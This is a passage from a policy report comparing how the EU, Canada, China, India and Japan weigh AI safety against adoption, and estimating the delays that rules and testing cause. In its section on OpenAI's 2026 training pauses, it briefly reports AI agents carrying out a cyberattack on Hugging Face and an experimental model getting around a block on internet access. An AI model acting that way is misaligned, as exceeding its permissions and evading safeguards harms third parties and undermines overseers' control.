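The sandboxes, which were supposed to help companies, are also late. The ban in the last row is new, and its inclusion in a simplification bill suggests that legislators did not see every safety rule as an obstacle. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. Together these changes look like an attempt to match the rules to the harm, although whether a system counts as a safety component now depends largely on the developer's own statement of its purpose.

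The Commission estimated that its proposals would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. Even if that were an annual saving, it would be less than 0.04% of the €1.2–1.4 trillion a year that Implement Consulting Group expects AI to add to the EU economy. The saving could matter to a small firm, but it is too small to support an argument about Europe's wealth. The Commission did not estimate the harm that postponing the duties by 16 months might allow.

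Some of that harm could continue after the duties begin. Under the Act's grace period, a developer that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, while a competitor launched two months later would have to comply. The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system more reliable. The legislators state that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. The written requirements are as protective as before, but more people will now be using systems that are exempt from them.

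Other critics, such as the legal scholar Raposo (2026), object that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the limited changes as a virtue because they keep the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. If Raposo is right about the burden, companies will still face it in December 2027, though with the standards finished. Otherwise, the EU has given up 16 months of protection to correct a problem it created.

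Because the change came at the last minute, companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to and were worse off than those that had waited. Some will probably remember this as the next deadline approaches. However, the Commission planned to expand supervision. Its AI Office would take over the oversight of many systems from national authorities, and the Commission estimated that the office needed 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, including 38 in new posts.

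By late 2026 the EU held that good safety rules help adoption and that rules without standards, guidance or inspectors hold it back. These views are compatible, but the EU has not yet shown that it can supply the standards and inspectors. Until it does, nobody can observe whether the high-risk duties help or slow the adoption of European AI.

### Canada: trust as the condition for adoption

Of the eight governments, Canada's is the most explicit in assuming that safety helps a country adopt AI. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, titled "AI for All" and published in June 2026, ministers write that "Trust is not a brake on innovation". They call safety the most fundamental form of trust and argue that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous, so a country that protects its people can "move faster, not slower".

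Canada's government bases its case for urgency on slow adoption. In the year to mid-2025, 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and the government wants 60% by 2034. According to *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the gap could drive talent and start-ups abroad, leave critical parts of the industry under foreign control and undermine public trust.

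The strategy attributes slow adoption to low trust, but that last item in the launch statement suggests that slow adoption may cause low trust. Both could be true, since people often distrust what they have never used. However, they call for different remedies. If distrust comes first, the government should test systems and publish the results before promoting them, whereas if inexperience comes first, it should give people good tools to use. Canada plans to do both, with more testing and free access to "trusted" AI agents for every post-secondary student.

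In Canada's strategy, ministers describe low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on confident use, and cite an international survey that ranks the country near the bottom on both. But they also report that 78% of the firms that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government calls this a "translation problem" and promises practical applications for particular industries. That seems a better answer for those firms than more safety assurance, which will not persuade a business that has no use for AI. Trust may matter more for employees and patients, who have to live with a system that someone else has bought.

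The strategy also reports that about 8% of small and medium-sized firms in Canada have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France, which are both subject to the AI Act. These figures count against the idea that Canada's lack of an AI law has given it a lead. They don't show that the Act helped, because its main duties had not begun to apply.

Canada could reach its target of a 3% increase in GDP, or nearly C$200 billion, without its AI strategy. The launch statement calls this growth "additional", but the strategy reports forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year before any effect from the strategy. Over five years, that comes to between 1.5% and about 5.6%. The government does publish this baseline, which most governments leave out, so readers can check the claim against it.

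The government will invest C$50 million in the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models. If the institute publishes those evaluations, buyers could rely on them, which they cannot do with the unpublished American testing framework. Ministers also plan a certification scheme for trustworthy products and new funding for standards, both of which would give buyers visible assurance.

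The institute's C$50 million is small given the strategy's claim that trust makes adoption possible. It is less than 2.5% of the strategy's spending, which totals more than C$2 billion according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). A programme to help artists use AI gets the same amount, and a first set of health projects gets C$200 million. Testing can be useful without costing as much as a supercomputer, but the strategy gives neither a budget nor a start date for the certification scheme. Darpan Magazine (2026) described the strategy as "light on timelines and details".

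The legislation that followed covers only part of the problem. Six days after the launch, the government introduced an online safety bill. *Bill C-34* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Torys, explains that the bill would regulate social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. A privacy bill came on 15 June. When it announced the second bill, the Government of Canada (2026) tied both bills to the strategy, which it said makes security and safety "paramount". The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that the government now had the tools it needed to deal with public distrust, according to The Logic (2026).

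The strategy warns that AI will make consequential decisions about people in hiring, lending, health care and public services. An earlier government proposed a law for such high-impact systems, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The new privacy bill contains nothing like it, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Canadians can still use privacy and human rights law after a lender's system treats them unfairly, but these bills would not create a general duty to test that system beforehand.

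The protections will also be slow to arrive. Members of Parliament could not begin work on either bill until they returned on 21 September, and CKOM (2026), a radio station, reported that the new regulator was expected to take 18 months. Canada's adoption programmes can start before then, which is the wrong order if adoption really depends on trust. If the programmes succeed anyway, trust was less of a constraint than ministers thought.

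### China: security on both sides of the argument

China's main policy on AI adoption is a set of opinions on "AI Plus" that the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its headline target, more ambitious than any set by the other governments discussed here, is for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

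The State Council puts safety among the foundations of this plan, in the last of eight supporting measures. It names opaque models, hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination as risks, and calls for monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. These risks partly concern reliability, and the listing of safety alongside data and computing power suggests that officials see it as a condition for wide use. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council calls for a system that tolerates trial and error in applications. This resembles premise 4, that early mistakes are easy to repair, although officials can tolerate errors in a factory's stock control but not in surgery.

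The five-year plan for 2026–2030 similarly pairs development with security. In their recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Communist Party's leaders made coordinating the two one of six guiding principles. They also called for fully implementing AI Plus and strengthening AI governance through laws, ethical norms and rules for applications. President Xi Jinping has long described security as the precondition for development and development as the guarantee of security. This formula does not specify what officials should do when the two conflict.

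Commentary on Chinese policy includes the slogan *bu fazhan shi zui da de bu anquan*, or "failing to develop is the greatest insecurity". The slogan does not appear in the AI Plus opinions or the 2023 rules for generative AI, but it shows how a term for safety, *anquan*, can be used to argue for faster development.

The slogan depends on *anquan* meaning both safety and security. A doctor who asks whether a diagnostic tool is *anquan* wants to know whether it will harm patients, while an official who worries about the country's *anquan* may be thinking of dependence on American chips or of military weakness. Someone who uses the slogan responds to the doctor's concern by raising the official's. In the inequality *A* + *H* > *D* × *t*, the harm from a bad tool belongs in *H*, and the slogan adds national insecurity to *D*, the loss from each month of delay. Calling this loss the greatest also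 means assuming that *D* × *t* will always be larger, which removes the need to estimate either side.

China's position is reasonable for a few strategic capabilities, because a country cut off from foreign technology may be less secure if its own industry is weak. The White House reasons in much the same way when it describes AI as a race for dominance. The argument does not apply to a province that spends three months checking software for benefit claims, because that delay does not expose China to foreign pressure.

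China's binding 2023 measures for generative AI, which Chatham House described as pairing development with security, depart from the slogan. They require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Few governments impose such a check before launch. The check deals heavily with political content, so much of the delay serves to control speech rather than protect people from faulty systems. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so most factories and laboratories can proceed without the check.

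Officials also softened the rules before they took effect. An April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Under the final text, providers are expected to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. China thus combines strict controls on public chatbots, light rules for industrial use and a general claim that development and security support each other.

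### India: what "innovation over restraint" means

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The drafting committee took the guidelines' seven principles from an earlier report for the central bank on AI in finance. The first is that trust is the foundation, because innovation and adoption will stagnate without it. The third is "innovation over restraint". The other five cover people, fairness, accountability, systems that users can understand, and, as a single principle, safety, resilience and sustainability.

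The explanation of the third principle gives responsible innovation priority over cautionary restraint "all other things being equal", a condition that may resolve the apparent conflict with the principle of trust. Read strictly, the condition makes the third principle a tie-breaker. The ministry would prefer releasing a system now to testing it for another three months if both had the same expected value. If the testing would prevent serious harm or raise trust, other things would not be equal and the principle would not apply. On this reading, trust ranks higher than innovation, as its description as the foundation suggests.

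In practice a tie-breaker can decide many cases, because officials rarely know the size of *H* before a system is in use and so often cannot show that one option is better. A presumption in favour of innovation then puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to wait. The heading is also easier to remember than the condition, and a minister who quotes only "innovation over restraint" presents a rule for close cases as a general preference for speed.

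The proposed institutions reflect the lighter reading of safety. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage and relied on existing laws, voluntary commitments and targeted amendments. It also proposed a governance group across ministries, a national database of AI incidents and a central role for the AI Safety Institute in testing and research. An incident database suits a country that prefers to act first, because it lets officials learn from mistakes if companies report them. However, companies have little reason to report embarrassing failures when reporting is voluntary.

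The government has been willing to impose binding rules when the harm was visible. In February 2026, it required online platforms to label AI-generated audio, images and video in response to deepfakes.

The clearest contrast with the first principle is in spending. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, in March 2024, it allotted about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly US$1.25 billion). Computing power received 4,563 crore, and "Safe and Trusted AI" received 20.46 crore (about US$2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total. The budget predates the guidelines and the safety institute, so later spending may be higher, and the money pays for more research in India than it would in London. Even so, a government that regarded trust as the foundation of adoption would probably spend a larger share on it.

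### Japan: reliability as a remedy for low use

Japan passed its first AI law in May 2025. The Cabinet Office justified it on the grounds that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many of its people were uneasy about the technology. According to the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

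The law promotes AI research and use, and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to write a national plan. It contains no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice, and businesses are expected to cooperate. Publicity might be enough to persuade a large Japanese company that values its reputation, but it is less likely to persuade a small foreign supplier with no office in the country.

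Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, with a title that presents "trustworthy AI" as the means of Japan's recovery. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI. It groups its measures under four aims: using AI, creating it, making it more reliable, and working alongside it. Making AI more reliable therefore ranks equally with adoption, and includes strengthening the AI Safety Institute, the government's evaluation body.

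The Japanese word for that aim, *shinraisei*, can mean reliability, as in a machine that rarely breaks down, or trustworthiness, as in an institution that deserves confidence. The double meaning suits the plan's argument that dependable systems will reassure the public, who will then use them. But it also obscures the need for the public to learn that the systems have improved, which they won't do from test reports that only specialists read.

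Ministers also see reliability as a commercial advantage. Japanese manufacturers built their export markets partly on quality, and the government hopes that the country's industrial data and reputation will help it sell AI for robots and factories. This resembles the Commission's "selling point" argument, but Japan wants to achieve reliability mainly through engineering and voluntary guidance.

The weakest part of the government's argument is its explanation of why people don't use AI. When the communications ministry asked people why they did not use generative AI, the most common answers were that they had no need for it or did not know how to use it. More reliable systems would help the second group only indirectly. They might do more for the first, since people can easily do without a tool that often gets things wrong, but the survey did not ask about that. As in Canada, the government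 may be right that reliability matters but wrong about how many people unreliable AI is holding back.

### What the differences track

| | Main assumption about safety | Binding rules made for AI | Signs of follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Aid to adoption; a burden where standards and guidance are missing | Yes, with the high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Clinical testing centres planned; one high-risk standard published by October 2026 |
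| Canada | Aid to adoption, stated outright | No general AI law; bills on privacy and online safety | C$50 million for the safety institute; certification scheme without a date |
| China | Development and security support each other; a slogan ranks development first | Yes, mainly for services offered to the public | Assessment and registration before launch; monitoring planned under AI Plus |
| India | Trust as the foundation; innovation preferred in close cases | Only for particular harms, such as deepfakes | Safety institute and incident database; 0.2% of the 2024 budget |
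| Japan | Reliability as a remedy for low use | A law without fines | Evaluation body; reliability as one of four aims |

Income does not reliably predict how these governments treat safety. Canada, Japan and the EU are rich and present safety as an aid to adoption, but so does India, which is much poorer. New Zealand is also rich, yet it nearly leaves safety out. Income may have more influence on what a government can pay for.

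A leading AI industry is a somewhat better predictor of urgent language. The United States and China have the strongest developers, and officials and commentators in both countries describe falling behind as a threat to national security. But the two countries regulate very differently, and China checks chatbots before launch despite its strong industry.

Low public trust seems to explain how Canada and Japan treat safety, since ministers in both countries cite it as a reason for their approach. That explanation doesn't fit New Zealand, whose minister told Cabinet that the public was uneasy about AI and then published a strategy that hardly addressed this. Nor does it fit India, which calls trust the foundation although its public is among the more favourable to AI in international surveys.

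Existing law may also affect how governments argue about safety. A government may find it easiest to say that safety helps adoption before companies have to pay to comply with safety rules. Canada has no general AI law, so it can praise safety without requiring anything of companies. The EU praised safety too, until the deadline for its high-risk duties approached and companies began to work out what compliance would cost. The United States fits this pattern only partly. The White House complains of regulatory burdens even though Congress has passed no general AI law, but many of its complaints concern state laws.

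Eight cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right. Even if each of the four factors were simply high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and eight cases could cover at most half of them. The cases are also not independent, because governments read one another's strategies and copy institutions such as the AI safety institute. And because the eight were not chosen at random, they are weak evidence about the six African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated low on safety.

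The change within the EU is more informative than the comparison between countries. In April 2025 the Commission presented the AI Act as a selling point, but by November it was asking for a postponement. Europe's income, AI industry and public trust in AI hardly changed in those months, so they cannot explain the shift. Possible explanations are the approaching deadline, the missing standards and the political pressure for competitiveness that followed Draghi's report.

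## How much safety rules and testing slow AI down

The European Commission accepted that safety rules can hold companies back when it asked to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. So premise 2 of the argument against safety work, that such work delays adoption, holds for at least some rules. The length of the delay still matters, because *t* in the inequality *A* + *H* > *D* × *t* could be two days or two years.

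People who complain that regulation slows AI may mean any of four costs:

- the money a company spends on compliance
- the time between finishing a product and releasing it
- the products that nobody launches, because developers give up or sell elsewhere
- the performance a product gives up to its safeguards

Safety rules and testing can raise a company's expenses, take up time, or keep a product from being released at all, but only the lost time is a delay in the strict sense. A company that hires two compliance officers may release its product on the same day as before and charge slightly more. A product that never appears is the worst outcome for the people who would have used it, and the hardest to count because nobody records abandoned ideas. Most of the European argument has been about money, which is the easiest effect to estimate but a poor guide to how much the rules slow AI down.

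### The dispute over the cost of the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it relied on cost estimates by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) based their estimates on a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, used standard German government tables to estimate the hours those tasks would take, and added the cost of outside purchases and extra staff.

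| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues then lowered it by about 36%, because companies would do some of this work without a law and would get faster with practice. Subtracting the work companies would do anyway is the Green Book's deduction for deadweight.

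The European Commission used only some of these figures in its impact assessment. It left out robustness and accuracy on the grounds that a company has to make its product work anyway, and it treated human oversight as a running cost for users, at €5,000–8,000 a year. After allowing for normal business practice, it estimated a cost of €6,000–7,000 per system. It expected 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, which gave a total of €100–500 million for 2025, plus about €100 million for checking compliance.

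Three months later, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) gave a far higher estimate, that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Its publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry think tank in the United States.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the supporting study's researchers, says that Mueller applied their 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and ignored what companies already do. It also objects that he counted whole sectors, such as education, as high-risk, although the Act counts only particular uses within them, such as assessing students.

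To see how much each assumption matters, one can apply them in turn to €65 billion, the Commission's upper estimate of AI investment in the EU in 2025:

| Assumptions | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI spending | €11.2 billion |
| 17%, but only for the 10% of systems that are high-risk | €1.1 billion |
| The same, less 36% for what companies would do anyway | €0.7 billion |
| The same, without robustness and human oversight | €0.3 billion |

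The top row is close to the Center's own figure for 2025, which Tech Monitor reported as over €10 billion. The result varies tenfold with the share of high-risk systems and about fourfold with the other two assumptions combined. Mueller agreed that the dispute depended on the high-risk share, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

The Commission was probably too optimistic about that share. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 AI systems under the draft rules. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not classify the other 40%. With a share of 18%, the figure in the third row of the table rises from €0.7 billion to €1.3 billion. If all the unclear systems were high-risk too, the figure would be €4.2 billion, still well under half of that in the top row.

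The Commission left robustness out of its cost estimate because it assumed companies would test their systems just as thoroughly without the law. If so, the requirement adds no cost, but it also prevents no harm. A government that uses this assumption to lower its cost estimate cannot also credit the requirement with making products safer.

For a small firm, the cost can be far above the average. Developers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for design, testing and corrections. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new one would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that this would cut profits by 40% at a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. That is about right for the first year. If the firm spreads the set-up cost over five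 years, the annual cost is at most about €137,000, or 14% of its profits.

Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already have such procedures, so counting them would be "misleading". This is plausible for a maker of medical devices but less so for a three-year-old company that sells recruitment software. The supporting study also left out external legal advice, which small firms are more likely to need.

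In 2021 the Commission estimated that the high-risk requirements would cost €100–500 million in total for 2025. It later expected to save €297–433 million with the Digital Omnibus, which trims and postpones the rules. The two figures cover somewhat different duties and periods, but it is odd that the expected savings are about as large as the original cost, and this raises doubts about the 2021 estimate.

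The €31 billion figure still appears in the title of an article by the head of an industry association, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). Yet Mueller's estimate averages only about €6 billion a year, or half a percent of what Implement Consulting Group expects AI to add to the EU economy each year after a decade. If safety rules seriously harm adoption, they must do so mainly by delaying or preventing products, and Mueller left those effects out of the €31 billion. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes a similar criticism of the CEPS study, that a total for compliance costs misses the effects on small firms, consumer trust and market uncertainty.

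### Investment and apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides the best evidence on products lost to regulation. It began to apply on a single day in May 2018, so economists could compare outcomes before and after.

In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared changes in venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally. After GDPR took effect, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week than the American trend implied, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

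These are large effects, but the working paper covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison also overstates the loss if investors moved money from Europe to America. When a fund backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses one deal and America gains one, so the gap grows by two.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which obscure app will become popular. Using a model of the app market, the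 economists estimated that GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third, but they did not put a value on the privacy consumers gained. Almost every app in the store was available in Europe, so the study had no good comparison group, and its estimates may include the effects of other changes in the store.

Both studies support premise 2 more strongly than any estimate of compliance costs does. How well they apply to AI depends on the rule. The GDPR applied at once to almost every business that handled personal data, including hobbyists whose apps earned too little to justify even a day of legal work. A general duty on everyone who builds an AI tool would probably have a similar effect. The AI Act's high-risk duties fall on a smaller group with paying customers, although a developer in the 40% of unclear cases might also decide that finding out whether the duties apply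 is not worth the trouble.

Privacy law has also interrupted AI use directly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block increased, which partly explains why the disruption was short. A rule that stopped a product before launch would meet less resistance, and the losses it caused would be harder to see, because nobody would yet depend on the product.

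### Approval delays for drugs and medical devices

Medicine has the longest experience with approval before sale. Until the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took about two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge manufacturers fees, hire more reviewers and commit to target dates. Review times roughly halved over the decade, while the standard of evidence stayed largely the same.

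Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated in 2008 that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life because the FDA approved drugs sooner. Their extreme upper limit for the life lost to drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years. Slow reviews had therefore done great harm, and the FDA removed much of the delay by hiring more staff. Its target dates for decisions may have helped less. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their analysis.

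Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) comes closest to separating the design of a rule from its strictness. She found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than the devices that followed it. Technical novelty explained little of the difference, and reviews became much shorter once the agency published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. Small firms were also less likely to be first in a new category, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

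Strict rules can also hold back new products and raise prices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied cases where the FDA moved a type of medical device into a lower risk class with lighter requirements. Compared with types that were not moved, the reclassified types attracted more new products and more firms, especially small firms, and prices fell. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise. This is strong evidence against the heavier requirements for those devices. However, the FDA chose which types to move, so they were probably safer than average. Rogers also suggests that manufacturers took more care because the change exposed them to more lawsuits, so a government that removed both approval requirements and liability could not expect the same result.

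Matthew Grennan and Robert Town reached a different conclusion for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. European rules required less testing than American rules, so Europeans got new stents earlier but their doctors knew less about them. Grennan and Town weighed earlier access against better information and estimated that the American requirements were close to the best level and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

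These findings apply most directly to medical AI, which the same agencies review. No government demands clinical trials for most other AI, so delays measured in years are a poor guide there. Approval is also harder for AI than for a stent because developers update their models often. If each update needs a new approval, users have to keep using an older and possibly worse version while they wait. The FDA now lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with the original application and then make those changes without another review. The agency still checks what the manufacturer may change and how it will test the result, but patients get the better version sooner.

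### Supervision that attracted investors

Britain's financial regulator opened its sandbox for new financial products in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that entered with similar firms that entered later or not at all. Over the next two years, firms in the sandbox raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. The effect was larger for smaller and younger firms, which investors know least about.

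This only partly supports the enabler assumption. The regulator picked promising applicants, and the comparison with later entrants corrects for this only if the early and late groups were alike. Capital raised measures investors' confidence, which may not lead to customers. And because a sandbox combines closer supervision with easier access to the market, the result shows that contact with a regulator is valuable to a young firm, not that stricter rules are. An AI sandbox may also do less for its members than the British one did, because a financial start-up there deals mainly with one regulator, whereas a company that sells the same AI model to banks, hospitals and schools must satisfy several.

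### What OpenAI's pauses cost

The most direct evidence on AI comes from 2026, when OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models. The first pause came after its AI agents carried out a cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training. The company writes that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

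OpenAI paused training again for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after an experimental model got around a block on internet access. The company said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed with tighter security and no internet access for the models in training (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

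In the delay model that uses an S-curve with a ceiling of 16% of GDP, an 11-day delay to every use of AI would eventually cost a country about 0.5% of one year's GDP. This is an upper limit, and the actual loss must be much smaller because customers kept the existing models, as they would during the American 30-day assessment, and OpenAI's competitors kept working. OpenAI lost more than its customers did, because rivals gain on a company that stops alone. It has since proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

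It is also doubtful that all 11 days should count as time lost to safety work. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It spent some of the lost time building protections that it could have built earlier, alongside other work. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim serves Anthropic's interests, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a developer that skips safety work may lose the same time later without being able to choose when.

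Monitoring takes computing power even when it doesn't halt any work. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. A company with spare chips can absorb the extra load and keep its schedule, but one already using all its chips will train more slowly.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a longer and more regular delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

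Because the wait would recur, it would delay AI development far more than either of OpenAI's pauses. Suppose a company needs nine months for each new generation of models. With the wait, it needs 11 or 12, so after five generations it is 10 to 15 months behind. Progress is slower throughout, as in Public First's scenario of a longer roll-out. The delay is shorter if the company can use the time for other preparations or if few models are strong enough to trigger the wait. The rule restricts only the model's role in building its successor, so the company could still offer the current model to customers.

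The Center for Data Innovation firmly opposed the AI Act in 2021. *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, which it published in September 2026, supports serious investment in testing, monitoring and security but opposes a slowdown. It argues that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for finding flaws and testing safeguards. That is a good reason to let safety researchers use a new model early, but a weaker objection to Amodei's wait, which would give them two or three months with the model before its successor arrives.

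### Whether such rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can meet requirements that a new competitor cannot, and it gains if the competitor gives up.

There is evidence that rules can favor large companies even when nobody intends it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the websites had dropped 15% of their suppliers. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising,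 which regulators watched most closely.

Safety rules impose fixed costs, which a firm with only one product cannot spread across others. A quality management system costs about the same whether a firm sells one product or fifty, and a single legal document can serve many markets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers both California's law on advanced models and the EU AI Act.

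But this objection applies to some safety rules much more than to others. Amodei's wait would bind only companies with a model much stronger than the last, so at first it would hold back the leaders and give followers time to catch up. A challenger would face it only after spending billions on computing to reach the frontier. The AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, apply directly to small firms. A government can reduce the damage by exempting small developers of low-risk systems, paying for shared testing facilities or publishing free templates. It could also check whether a proposed rule requires only what the companies supporting it already do, because such a rule will cost them nothing and may still shut out others.

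A rule that helps incumbents may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. But regulatory capture is a reason to also count the loss of competition against the rule, and to be wary of developers' own estimates of its benefits.

### Which measures take much time

| Measure | Time | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector's review of one system's documents under the AI Act | 1–2.5 days | Whether an inspector is available |
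| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | 11 days | Gaps in earlier safeguards |
| Voluntary assessment before release in the United States | Up to 30 days | Whether other preparations continue |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60–90 days each time | How many models trigger it |
| Putting one technical standard into practice | 6–12 months | When the standard appears and how many apply |
| FDA review of the first device of a new type | 7.2 months longer than for later ones | Whether guidelines exist |

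The Commission estimates that the document review takes an inspector a few days, while the EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months. The preparations around the review take much longer than the review itself. Renda and colleagues warned in 2021 that qualified inspection bodies were in extremely short supply, and the standards came years late. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives 6–12 months as a realistic period for adopting a single standard, at a time when Europe's standards bodies were planning about 35. Firms can work on several standards at once, but they can't start until those standards are written.

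The delays caused by most AI rules so far come more from how the rules are designed than from how strict they are. Clear guidelines shortened device reviews without lowering the standard, and extra staff did the same for drug reviews. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) recommends similar changes to the AI Act, including clearer rules and fewer overlaps between laws, and distinguishes them from deregulation. Testing during development and monitoring after release don't have to delay a launch.

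The strictness of rules matters most in two situations. A regulator that wants to know whether patients live longer has to wait for survival data, however well it organises its work. And even a light duty, if it covers every developer, may drive out products that earn too little to pay for a lawyer, as the GDPR did with apps. Better guidance would have saved some of those apps, though fewer than an exemption.

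## Why organisations hold back from AI or abandon it

Premise 3 of the argument against safety work is that safety work does not widen or prolong adoption enough to make up for the delay it causes. This is true if organisations avoid AI for reasons that safety work cannot change, such as having no use for it, but false if many avoid it, or abandon it after a trial, because the systems make too many mistakes.

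### What non-users answer

EU countries ask firms with at least ten employees the same questions. In Luxembourg's version, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), firms that don't use AI first report whether they have ever considered using it. Only those that answer yes are then asked why they don't use it, and they can select any of eight reasons: cost, lack of expertise, incompatible systems, poor data, privacy, unclear legal consequences, ethics, and AI not being useful.

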